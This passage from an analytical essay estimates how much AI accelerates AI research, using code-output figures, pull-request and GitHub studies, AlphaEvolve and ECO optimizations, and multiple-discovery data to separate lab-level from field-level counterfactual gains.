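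Programmers have long distrusted counts of lines of code. In *Programmer "Productivity"*, the economist Brad DeLong retells a possibly apocryphal story about joint projects between IBM and Microsoft. IBM claimed the larger contribution because its teams had written more lines, while Microsoft took more pride in how much code it had refactored (restructured without changing what it does). An engineer who replaces 500 lines with 50 that do the same job improves the program but lowers the line count.

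### From eight times the code to 2.83 times the output

In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa tried to estimate how much faster Anthropic's researchers must have become, across all their work, to produce that much code. This is the serial labour acceleration, which he calls researcher uplift. The assumptions and conclusion are his own, and some of his colleagues disagree with them.

Kwa's simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas formula M^β, where M is the growth in code (8-fold) and β is coding's share of working time before AI (one half). If AI speeds up only the coding, the uplift is 8^0.5, or about 2.83. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 2 if coding took a third of the time and about 4.3 if it took 70%.

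The elasticity of substitution between code and other work matters much less:

| Elasticity | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8x | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91 |

When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who can code faster shift their time to other tasks. They could then have merged eight times as much code only if AI had made coding far more than eight times as fast, and such a large gain frees a lot of time. When code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their time coding, so a much smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the same output. These two effects on the estimated research speedup almost cancel if code output has grown by a factor near 7.4 (*e*², where *e* is the base of natural logarithms), which is close to 8. If we knew only that coding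 was eight times as fast per hour, the estimated research speedup would range from 2.2 to 4.5 over the same range of elasticities. Kwa therefore prefers data on code output to data on coding speed.

Kwa also argues that the eightfold rise rules out a severe bottleneck outside coding. If the elasticity were zero, researchers would have no reason to write more than twice as much code, because the rest of their work could not keep up. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of his note pointed out that this holds only if researchers shift their time to where it helps most and write no useless code. Merging unneeded code could raise the count eightfold even with a severe bottleneck. The count is therefore evidence against a bottleneck only for someone who already believes the extra code is useful.

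AI probably helps less with code where mistakes have serious consequences. In a second version of the model, the speed-up for high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up for low-stakes code, so AI that makes low-stakes code 23 times as fast to write makes high-stakes code only 2.8 times as fast. Much of the eightfold growth then consists of low-stakes lines, and the uplift falls to 2.33 if such code took up 90% of coding time before AI, or 2.66 if it took up 30%.

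Neither version allows for differences between people. Kwa treats the 8 as an average over all contributors, although Anthropic wrote of "the typical engineer". Suppose nine engineers in ten write three times as much code as before and the tenth, who runs many agents at once, writes 53 times as much, so that the average is 8. Kwa's formula gives each of the nine an uplift of 1.7 and the tenth an uplift of 7.3. The average uplift is then 2.3, rather than the 2.83 that comes from applying the formula to the average of 8.

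### Discounting the extra code

AI may write more lines of code to do the same job. In METR's early-2025 trial, ten developers finished tasks both with and without AI, and their AI-assisted work had an estimated 1.83 times as many lines as their unassisted work (confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57). If Anthropic's code has become wordier by the same factor, the company's useful output has grown about 4.4-fold, and the model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

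Kwa doubts that verbosity inflates the count much more than twofold. He argues that AI already wrote most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models do not seem much wordier. So even if verbosity explained all of the first 2.5-fold rise, a real increase of 3.2-fold would remain, which implies an uplift of about 1.8. He concedes that code could become more bloated once researchers have no time to read it.

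Other code does something new but contributes little to research. Kwa's examples from METR include drawing a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. The formulas already assume that each addition is worth less than the last, so they need a further discount only if people write more of this code than the formulas predict. Kwa suggests a lower bound on the code's value. Someone who spends an hour with AI on a job that would take 25 hours by hand presumably thinks the result is worth an hour, so the code has at least 4% of the usual value of 25 hours' work. This bound is too low to support the estimate much.

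People may also code more because they enjoy it. Anthropic says it does not reward staff for lines of code. But developers in METR's first trial chose to use AI even though it slowed them down, and Kwa thinks coding with AI is often more fun than coding used to be. If Anthropic's researchers had gone from spending half their time on code to three quarters, they would have half as much time for planning experiments and interpreting results, and the uplift would be (8 × 0.5)^0.5, or 2.

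The average also depends on whom Anthropic counts as an active contributor, which is anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. If half of a company's contributors write 100 lines a day and half write 10, the average is 55. If those who write 10 stop coding and drop out of the count, the average rises to 100 even though nobody is writing more. Kwa considers such a large change unlikely. AI may well have had the opposite effect, lowering the average by drawing managers and sales staff into coding.

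His colleague Nate Rush, who worked on METR's first trial, accepts that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa relies too heavily on one metric. If AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, Rush argues, the real growth in code is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's simple formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. After considering the objections, Kwa puts his central estimate at about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Any AI help with other work would raise the uplift, and a 1.3-fold speed-up in that work would raise the original 2.83 to 3.22.

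Rush's discounts are guesses, and so is Kwa's view that the true discounts are smaller. The eightfold figure is therefore compatible with an uplift anywhere from about 1.5 to 3. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers divide their time and how much of a sample of merged code its staff consider useful.

### From faster researchers to faster research

In April, Anthropic had said that AI's effect was "well short" of doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa thinks this is consistent with an uplift of 2.83, because research also depends on computing power. With Greenblatt's labour exponent of 0.55 and fixed compute, research would run about 1.77 times as fast (2.83^0.55). Doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 3.5, which Kwa thinks could come within a year or so.

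Greenblatt's full conversion, which also counts larger training runs, turns the 1.77 into overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 gives progress 1.44 times as fast, and Rush's figures give about 1.2 times. An eightfold rise in code may therefore have made Anthropic's models improve only 20% to 50% faster.

### A company that set out to double its output

Verbose code inflates a count of pull requests less than a count of lines, because a long-winded change still counts as one pull request. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits, so its results are probably better than average.

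The data cover 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. For their estimates, He and colleagues used the 564 who were active in at least three months, of whom 451 adopted Cursor or Claude Code and 113 never did. They used difference-in-differences, comparing adopters with co-workers whose use of AI did not change in the same months.

| Comparison | Pull requests per developer |
|---|---|
| April 2026 against early 2025, with no adjustment | 2.09x |
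| Effect of AI at April 2026 levels of use, adjusted for company-wide changes each month | 1.46x |
| Average effect over all months of AI use, same adjustment | 1.22x |
| Average effect, compared only with developers who had not yet adopted | 1.14x to 1.18x |

In the preferred estimate, AI accounts for a factor of 1.46 in the company's doubling, which leaves a factor of about 1.43 for everything else that changed across the company. Some of that remainder may also be due to AI, because 36 of the 113 supposed non-users had submitted at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written.

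The 1.46 estimate may also be too high. Developers gained only about 12% when they first adopted AI, and most of the estimated benefit comes from output rising as they used it more. Part of that relationship probably reflects busy developers using AI more. The last row of the table avoids using existing adopters as a comparison, but neither of its two estimates is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods wrongly attribute the steep rise of early 2026 to the time period rather than to AI. They consider the direction of the effect much better established than its size.

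The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, while the average number of files in each hardly changed. This suggests that developers did not split their work into more pieces, even though a public target gives people a reason to do so. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Bug fixes and new features grew faster than pull requests in general, so developers did not reach the target by submitting routine updates. These findings do not establish what the added code was worth, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

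The extra code also had to pass review. Pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and left written comments on 21%, down from 39%. Automated reviewers took over much of the reviewing. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but slower damage to the code could have gone unnoticed.

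Pull request counts also don't account for the cost of the tools. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold.

### Code that reaches users

Demirer and colleagues, whose study of GitHub users found far larger gains in code changes than in releases, measured output at several stages between the two. These are the combined effects of autocompletion and both kinds of agent (those that a developer supervises and those that work alone), 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

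| Measure | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Kwa's simple formula would give these developers an uplift of 4.2 based on their lines of code and 1.7 based on their commits. An estimate based on lines can therefore be far off even if the formula's economic assumptions are correct. More verbose code may explain part of the gap, but the gains also shrink between commits and releases, neither of which counts lines.

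Demirer and colleagues paired each AI adopter with a similar developer from exactly one year earlier who had submitted a pull request on the matching date. Going back a year largely keeps hidden AI users out of the comparison group, but it also means that anything else that raised output during the year counts as an effect of AI. To check for this, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, but commits rose by a lasting 23% after developers adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software. Even if that whole rise were bias, it would explain only a small part of the 180% increase in commits after AI adoption.

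The estimate for releases covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption. It leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot publish releases themselves. Among supervised agents, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the estimated effects of GitHub's agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero.

To explain the pattern, Demirer and colleagues fitted a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. The fit gave the elasticity of 0.25, half the minimum that Kwa considers plausible. If AI increased the number of lines eightfold and changed nothing else, the model would predict about 9% more releases. But Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at each later stage fixed, which they call a significant simplification. Kwa lets researchers spend the time they save on whatever is holding them back, and they can surely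 do some of that. Demirer's model also underestimates the effect of agents, which help with later stages as well as with writing code.

The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept declining. The additional apps may be poor, or users may not have found them yet. This is weak evidence about AI laboratories, because an app has to compete for the public's attention, while a laboratory can immediately use a training method that works.

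### The output closest to research progress

Releases are the measure in these studies closest to research progress, because someone has judged the work worth finishing. They are still a poor measure of a laboratory's progress, because much research code is written to answer a question. A rough script that rules out a bad idea in a day can be worth more than a polished tool that the company maintains for years.

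An AI lab's closest equivalent of a software release is a finding that survives testing and goes into the training of the next model. Its value is the compute it saves, or the performance it adds for the same compute. Suppose a team with a fixed supply of chips merges eight times as much code as before, completes three times as many experiments, and finds improvements that save 1.5 times as much compute per year. The 1.5 is the best guide to how much the team's research has sped up.

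Over a few months, the number of completed experiments would be a steadier measure than the number of adopted findings, which are rare, provided that the laboratory also reports how much computing power the experiments used. Neither count identifies AI's share by itself. In a trial or staggered rollout, though, inferring research progress from adopted findings would require few assumptions, whereas inferring it from lines of code would require most of Kwa's.

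## Optimizations that AI systems found inside AI companies

AI companies have published some optimizations that AI systems found. These seem to be the cleanest evidence of AI's contribution, because each is an identifiable change that the company can switch off to measure its effect. If an AI system rewrites the rule that assigns jobs to machines, the company can run the old rule on half its machines and the new rule on the other half, then compare how much work each half completes. Both halves benefit from the same staff and the same published ideas, so neither factor can explain a difference between them.

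However, this comparison measures the value of the new rule, which may be much larger than the value AI added. The two are equal only if nobody would have found an equally good rule without AI.

### How AlphaEvolve searches

The best-documented case is AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a system that improves a program through many rounds of small changes. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a scoring function that runs any version of the program and returns one or more numbers. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

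1. It draws an earlier program from its database, adds a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A language model proposes changes. The 2025 version used Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick proposals and Gemini 2.0 Pro for fewer, better ones.
3. The scoring function runs the changed program, usually on easy tests first so that bad candidates drop out cheaply.
4. Promising programs go back into the database, which keeps a variety of approaches as well as the best scorers.

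On two mathematical tasks, results got worse when the researchers removed AlphaEvolve's evolutionary loop. On one of those tasks, using only a small model also made results worse. AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs problems whose solutions can be scored automatically, so it can search for a faster program but not for the most worthwhile research question.

### What Google put into use

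Google's data centres waste capacity when a machine runs out of one resource, such as memory, but still has processor time to spare. Starting from the existing rule for assigning jobs to machines, AlphaEvolve found a short formula based on the share of a machine's free processor capacity and free memory that a job would use. Novikov and colleagues scored candidates in a simulator built from past workloads and tested the winner on recent data that the search had not used. Google then adopted the rule across its data centres, and measurements after deployment confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Only part of that goes to AI research, since the same data centres run Google's other services.

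AlphaEvolve also sped up a kernel, a small program that carries out one operation on a chip. This one multiplies matrices when Google trains Gemini, and it has to divide large matrices into tiles of a suitable size. AlphaEvolve's rule for choosing the tile size made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and it reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of the kernel could have saved more than that.

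Cunningham and colleagues use a working figure in which algorithmic efficiency triples every year. At that pace, a 1% cut in training time equals about three days of ordinary progress, and matching a year of progress would take about 110 such cuts. Novikov and colleagues themselves call the gains so far "moderate".

In a third case, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's TPUs. Google integrated the change into an upcoming chip, but other design tools independently found the same improvement at a later stage, so the finished chip would probably have been just as good without AlphaEvolve.

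Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year later, reports that Google now regularly uses the system in designing TPUs. In two days, AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in a cache (fast temporary storage), where earlier work had taken people months. It cut the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage by 20%. The update does not report a total saving.

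Google has a second system, ECO, which searches billions of lines of code for known kinds of inefficiency and has a language model fix them. Lin, Maas and colleagues (2025) report in *ECO* that over 6,400 changes were accepted and fewer than 0.5% of them had to be undone. They tracked how much processor time each version of the code used and measured savings equivalent to several hundred thousand processor cores. Outside Google, *Kernel-Smith* (2026) describes AI-generated kernels that its developers integrated into SGLang and LMDeploy, two open-source programs for serving language models.

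### Much larger gains in tests

Anthropic asks each new Claude model to take code that trains a small AI model and make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

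The multiple is measured against the starting code, so the possible gain depends on how much room for improvement that code leaves. Anthropic warns that the multiple "should not be read as a real-world training speedup" and considers comparisons between models, or with a person on the same task, more informative. Experts have usually spent years improving the code that trains a company's largest models, so far less waste remains. That code also has to coordinate thousands of chips, which training a small model may not require. The contrast with Google's 1% therefore mostly reflects the different starting points. For the same reason, a report that AlphaEvolve doubled the training speed of a model at the payments company Klarna does not mean that it could do anything similar for Gemini.

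Anthropic has also tested agents on safety research. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) announced the April experiment on weak models supervising stronger ones, in which agents did far better than two human researchers. But the agents used about $18,000 of computing power and had roughly ten times as many working hours. In August, Anthropic reported that automated researchers had found training methods that reduced all ten faults it had assigned them, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), without making the models less capable. For deception, the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap between the untreated model's score and a perfect score, compared with 20% for human researchers.

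The April result had not transferred cleanly to production-size models. The August methods also worked on safety tests that Anthropic had withheld from the search and on models more than four times as large, which makes them more likely to be useful in practice. But the baseline was still an untreated test model. A model nearing release has usually had substantial safety training already, so the same methods may add less to it.

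| Result | Where measured | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7% of computing resources recovered | Google's data centres | The previous rule |
| Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% lower | Google's chips, then Gemini's training | A rule designed by experts |
| Attention kernel 32% faster | A test on one model configuration | Code already optimized by a compiler |
| Training code 52 times as fast | A test on a small model | Deliberately improvable starting code |
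| 85% of the deception gap closed | Safety tests | An untreated model |

Shen, Huang and Dong (2026) point out in *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* that a score from a simulator or a recorded workload is only a proxy for performance in use, so a candidate with a high score may cost more once a company deploys it. Google checked its scheduling rule after deployment, so its 0.7% figure is better evidence than most of the larger figures.

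### Value and delay

Suppose a company spends $100 million a month on training, and an AI system finds a change that cuts this by 1%. The change saves $1 million a month, but AI deserves credit only for the savings made before engineers would have found the change themselves. If they would have needed another six months, AI's contribution is $6 million, less the cost of the search.

The search may be cheap. According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve needs thousands of proposals rather than millions, and can spend around 100 hours of computing time testing each one. With 2,000 proposals and an assumed price of $2 an hour, a search would cost at most about $400,000, plus the time people spend setting it up.

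| Without AI | Value of the lead | After the search cost |
|---|---|---|
| Other tools would have found it at once | $0 | −$0.4 million |
| Engineers would have needed 6 months | $6 million | $5.6 million |
| Engineers would have needed 24 months, but the company replaces the chips after 18 | $18 million | $17.6 million |

The value in the last row is limited because a kernel tuned for one chip may be useless on the next. Growth in spending, however, would make the six-month lead worth more. If the training budget grew fourfold a year, the lead would be worth about $8.2 million instead of $6 million. The calculation should also include the time of any engineers who would have worked on the problem and are now free to do something else.

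The delay before engineers would have found an optimization without AI matters as much as the size of the saving, and larger savings may have shorter delays. Companies put their best engineers on the kernels that cost the most to run, so someone would probably have improved Gemini's kernel before long. But Lin and colleagues cite a finding that a large fraction of processor time in Google's data centres goes to workloads too small to justify optimizing by hand, so many of ECO's changes might never have been made without AI. Many small fixes of this kind could have a larger counterfactual effect than one large optimization with the same total saving.

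### Estimating how long engineers would have taken

Engineers' earlier attempts can help estimate how long they would have taken without AI. For example, if they had been making a kernel 5% faster every six months, they would have needed about two years to make it 23% faster. This assumes a steady pace, although further gains often get harder to find. Novikov and colleagues estimate that engineers would have needed several months of dedicated work on the kernel, but that excludes any time before the work began. If the engineers had been busy with other projects for half a year, the delay would have been half a year longer.

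The baseline should also include competing methods. Google chose AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule over one from deep reinforcement learning, partly because it performed better and partly because engineers could read and debug it. If the reinforcement learning rule would have recovered 0.5% of computing resources (an invented figure), AlphaEvolve's contribution would be 0.2% rather than 0.7%. Whether using that rule counts as "without AI" depends again on which AI the baseline removes. Lin and colleagues compared ECO with a standard checking tool on one common inefficiency, and the tool could reliably fix only one of the six forms that ECO fixed.

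Waiting to see when engineers find the scheduling rule on their own can't show how long they would have taken without AI, because they have no reason to look for a rule they already have. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that the rule had been in production for over a year. Imitation by others is also weak evidence. Five months after AlphaEvolve's announcement, *CodeEvolve* (2025) presented an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, but its developers were also using AI and knew which scores were attainable.

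A more direct method is to give a human team the same problem, starting program, scoring function and computing budget, but no AI. The team would not be told what AI found, because even knowing that a 23% gain exists would make people search longer. Such teams are expensive, so a company would do this for a random sample of problems. If a team gave up after three months without success, the company would learn only that the delay without AI was longer than three months.

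Expert forecasts are cheaper, but the experts should answer before they see the result. AlphaEvolve's scheduling formula is only a few lines long, and many engineers who read it would probably think they could have found it quickly. While the search is running, the company could ask the team how long it would expect to take to recover another 0.7% without AI. If the answers imply a 50% chance of three months, a 30% chance of a year, and a 20% chance of three years, the average delay is 12.3 months, about four times the most likely one. If the chips last only 18 months, the average useful lead is 8.7 months and the 1% saving is worth $8.7 million. Comparing some forecasts with how long the human teams took would show how far to trust the rest.

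The lead also ends early if a rival would have published the same idea.

### What a list of successes leaves out

Google describes its 2026 update as a collection of AlphaEvolve's "most significant impact", so it omits the searches that found nothing. For mathematics, however, Novikov and colleagues report results across more than 50 problems. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solution on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. In the training example, if only one search in five succeeded, the company would pay about $2 million for each success, and the six-month lead would be worth $4 million instead of $5.6 million.

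Automatic tests or human reviewers rejected about 43% of ECO's proposed changes for one common type of inefficiency, 52% for another and 84% for a third, which required the model to restructure larger pieces of code. Google has offered all its cloud customers paid access to AlphaEvolve since July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*), so outsiders could now collect similar figures by running it on a random sample of problems and publishing every outcome.

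The choice of cases can reverse a result. Anthropic took 129 moments in which a researcher working with Claude had pursued an unhelpful direction, and had Claude models propose a next step. A separate Claude rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 64% of these cases. In another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

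Lists of AI discoveries also include little about what people contributed. Someone has to notice that a problem is worth solving, supply the first program and write a score that rewards the right thing. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead AlphaEvolve to valid mathematical solutions. ECO draws on tens of thousands of improvements that Google's engineers had made by hand. Many of these savings would have come later or not at all without AI, but the same is true without the engineers. Crediting AI with the whole saving therefore does not mean that people contributed nothing.

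Much of AI's help never produces a discovery to put on the list. Anthropic estimates that automatic review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, but when a bug never reaches users, there is no measured saving. There is also none when AI saves each of a thousand researchers an hour a week, though those hours add up to the working time of 25 people.

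The sum of the published savings is neither a safe lower bound nor an upper bound on AI's contribution. It may be too high because engineers would have found some of the changes anyway, because failed searches cost money, and because savings overlap. For example, two changes that each halve the running time of the same kernel save 75% of it together, but adding their savings gives 100%. The sum may be too low because it omits everyday help and any discoveries that companies keep secret.

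A laboratory could get much closer to a lower bound by registering every search before it begins, measuring the results in production, and counting only the AI's estimated lead over the laboratory's engineers. The result could still overstate AI's total contribution if the laboratory's other uses of AI did more harm than good, for example by slowing code review.

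## Simultaneous discovery and the choice between one laboratory and the whole field

When AI finds a technique sooner than a laboratory's own engineers would have, the difference in time can overstate what the laboratory gained, because another laboratory might have published the same technique before those engineers found it. How much this matters depends on how often several groups make the same discovery, how far apart in time they make it, and whether the other groups also needed AI.

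### How often groups make the same discovery

Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray disclosed their telephones on the same day. Sociologists call such cases multiples. William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 of them in 1922. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place and do not depend on any single inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton went further in a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, proposing that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". On his view, the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once.

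INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist* recounts critics' objection that the 1922 list was imprecise about what counts as the same idea. Inventors in three countries have a claim to the lightbulb, for example, and whether their lamps were one invention or three depends on how much detail one ignores. Merton's *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963) counts as multiples both discoveries made at almost the same moment and cases where a scientist unknowingly repeats a discovery from years before. For counterfactual attribution, a second discoverer who arrives after a month is very different from one who arrives after 30 years. The lists also leave out everything that only one group discovered, so they cannot show how common multiples are.

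Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured how often simultaneous discovery occurs in structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require each team to upload its structure to a shared database before publication, and the database usually hides the entry for two to six months. If a second team uploads the same structure during that time, it cannot have copied the first team's entry. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%. This counts only races in which both teams finished, so more than 5% of projects probably had competition.

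New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?*, a review of the research, collects other measurements:

| Field | What counts as the same discovery | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and natural sciences, 1966 | A scientist says that someone else got there first on their current project | 1.2% so far, or about 2.5% over a whole project |
| Evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | Several papers introduce the same lasting technical term in the same year | 5.6% of terms |
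| Biology and medicine | Later papers regularly cite two papers side by side for one idea | 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers |
| US patents, 1998–2014 | The patent office rules on rival claims to one invention | 0.02% of applications |

The pairs in the third row come from an algorithm by Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation. The algorithm misses papers with few citations, so it cannot give an overall rate. But it scores each pair on four measures of similarity, including how alike the texts are and how many months apart the papers appeared. Users can decide how alike two papers must be to count, which partly answers the objection to the older lists.

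Low rates of simultaneous discovery do not refute Merton, because scientists stop looking for a discovery once it is public. But the low rates do suggest that a second discovery could take a long time. If the chance that someone else makes a discovery is 3% a year, there is a 54% chance that nobody else will have made it after 20 years.

Ideas that look valuable in advance attract far more competition. The most popular group of similar proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group, according to New Things Under the Sun. Stein (2021) found that teams finish promising structures faster, though at lower quality. AI laboratories all want cheaper training and better reasoning, so several of them are probably pursuing the most obviously useful techniques at any time. A second laboratory is much less likely to discover a technique whose value nobody foresaw, so an AI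 system that finds one by chance could put its laboratory years ahead.

Researchers seem to be poor judges of how close their rivals are. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to publish first once they had submitted a paper. The average answer was 27%, but the true figure was about 3%. If AI researchers are equally pessimistic, they will too often say that a competitor was about to find a technique, and AI will get too little credit for finding it first.

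### Reasoning models: discovered or copied?

A recent example from AI is the reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Three companies released reasoning models within about five months of each other. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek-R1, the first really capable reasoning model with open weights, followed four months later, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI lists as a reasoning model, came out in February 2025.

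These dates do not show that the companies discovered the technique independently, because OpenAI's rivals knew from September that such a model was possible and could study its answers. But the rivals may already have been working on their own versions for some time.

The difference matters because only an independent discoverer would have had the technique without the first laboratory. Suppose a rival starts using a technique four months after the first laboratory because it hired one of that laboratory's engineers. If the first laboratory had never found the technique, the engineer could not have passed it on, and the rival would have gone without it too. The same is true if the rival learned the technique from a leak or a published paper.

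Many discoveries are only partly independent. Hill and Stein also studied teams that had collected their experimental data but not yet uploaded a structure when a rival published. These teams took 1.4 years longer to finish than teams whose rivals published later, and they more often used the winner's structure to solve their own. They had chosen the problem independently but finished it with help, so we cannot tell from their completion dates how long they would have taken alone.

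AI laboratories could adopt the protein database's solution by depositing sealed, dated descriptions of their techniques with a trusted third party. When one laboratory published a technique, an auditor could check which others already had it. The deposits would not rule out earlier leaks, but combined with provenance records they could show whether each laboratory had relied on AI.

### One technique, two counterfactuals

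Suppose laboratory A finds a training technique today with AI's help and publishes it. Laboratory B, which also uses AI, would have found and published it independently in four months. Without AI, the staff of either laboratory would have needed nine months.

The lab-level counterfactual removes AI only from A. A would then learn the technique from B's paper in month four, so A's AI has saved it four months. The field-level counterfactual removes AI from every laboratory. B then loses its early discovery too, and nobody has the technique until month nine, so AI has saved the field nine months. If B could have found the technique in four months without AI, both counterfactuals would give four months.

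The result for other laboratories depends on whether A publishes:

| Case | When A has the technique | When everyone else has it |
|---|---|---|
| All have AI, and A publishes | Now | Now |
| All have AI, and A keeps the technique secret | Now | Month 4 |
| Only A lacks AI | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Nobody has AI | Month 9 | Month 9 |

If A keeps the technique secret, A's AI doesn't help the other laboratories, which get the technique from B in month four whether or not A uses AI. B's AI still gets it to them five months earlier than in a world without AI. But if A's models are the best, a measure of the field based only on the best model might rise immediately.

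In practice, nobody would know that B was exactly four months away. Suppose instead that some rival might publish at any time, with the same chance each month until someone does. A's expected loss is then the average wait for a rival's paper, capped at the nine months its own staff would need:

| Chance that a rival publishes within a year | Expected loss if only A lacks AI |
|---|---|
| 3% | 8.9 months |
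| 10% | 8.7 months |
| 50% | 7.0 months |
| 90% | 4.3 months |

The field-level loss is nine months in every row, provided the rivals also depend on AI. At the rates found in structural biology, the two counterfactuals therefore give almost the same result. They differ substantially only for techniques that other laboratories are likely to publish within months.

The calculation assumes that A would notice a rival's paper and use it at once. Merton points out that scientists often overlook a published discovery until someone makes it again. If A needed two months to recognise the value of B's paper, losing AI would delay A by six months instead of four.

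### Why the effects do not add up

Adding up AI's effects at each laboratory can underestimate its effect on the field. In the example where A publishes, removing only A's AI delays the technique by four months. Removing only B's AI causes no delay, because A still publishes today. The sum is four months, but removing AI from both laboratories delays the technique by nine months. If A and B had found it on the same day, the sum would be zero.

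Merton criticised the claim that all but one of the people who make the same discovery are superfluous, which involves a similar mistake. We know who solved a problem but usually not how many others tried and failed, so a discovery that seems inevitable may not happen if fewer people work on it. Removing AI from every laboratory would likewise reduce the number of serious attempts, even if any one laboratory could manage without AI while the others kept theirs.

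Adding up the time each laboratory saved can also overstate AI's effect when laboratories duplicate one another's work. Suppose ten laboratories each use AI to find the same technique and keep it secret. If each correctly reports that AI saved it nine months, the total is 90 months, but together they have found only one technique, nine months sooner than they would have without AI.

Duplication could become more common if laboratories ask similar models similar questions. Secrecy may make it less common. During the First World War, scientists on opposing sides had little access to each other's work, and their research topics became less similar, according to New Things Under the Sun. AI laboratories that stopped publishing might also pursue different ideas. Other laboratories would then be less likely to make the same discoveries, and the lab-level loss from removing AI would be closer to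 the field-level loss.

### Which counterfactual for which decision?

A company deciding whether to stop using AI in its own research needs the lab-level counterfactual, since its rivals would probably continue. But a safety threshold based on that counterfactual could be too hard to reach. Suppose every laboratory gains 20 points a year on a capability index and would gain only 10 if nobody had AI. If only one laboratory went without AI, it could still use what the others publish and would gain 16. The AI-attributable acceleration is then 1.25 (20/16) at the lab level and 2 (20/10) at the field level, so every company could truthfully report 1.25 even though AI had doubled the pace of the whole field.

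The baseline "without significant AI contributions" in Anthropic's threshold could exclude contributions from Anthropic's own models only, or from any company's models. The broader reading seems to fit the threshold's purpose better. The threshold is meant to warn that automation is driving progress, and ideas found by a rival's AI can also help Anthropic's models improve faster. The test's comparison with the fastest past rate is already closer to this reading, because that rate probably comes from a time when neither Anthropic nor its rivals had much help from AI.

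A government concerned about the overall pace of AI needs the field-level counterfactual, but no government controls the whole field. If laboratory A is in its country and laboratory B is abroad, banning AI-assisted research at home would delay the technique by four months, while an international ban would delay it by nine. To evaluate a national policy, the government therefore needs a third counterfactual, in which domestic laboratories lack AI and foreign ones keep it. If most of the leading laboratories are in one country, that country's counterfactual will be close to the field-level one.

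### How long does a lead last?

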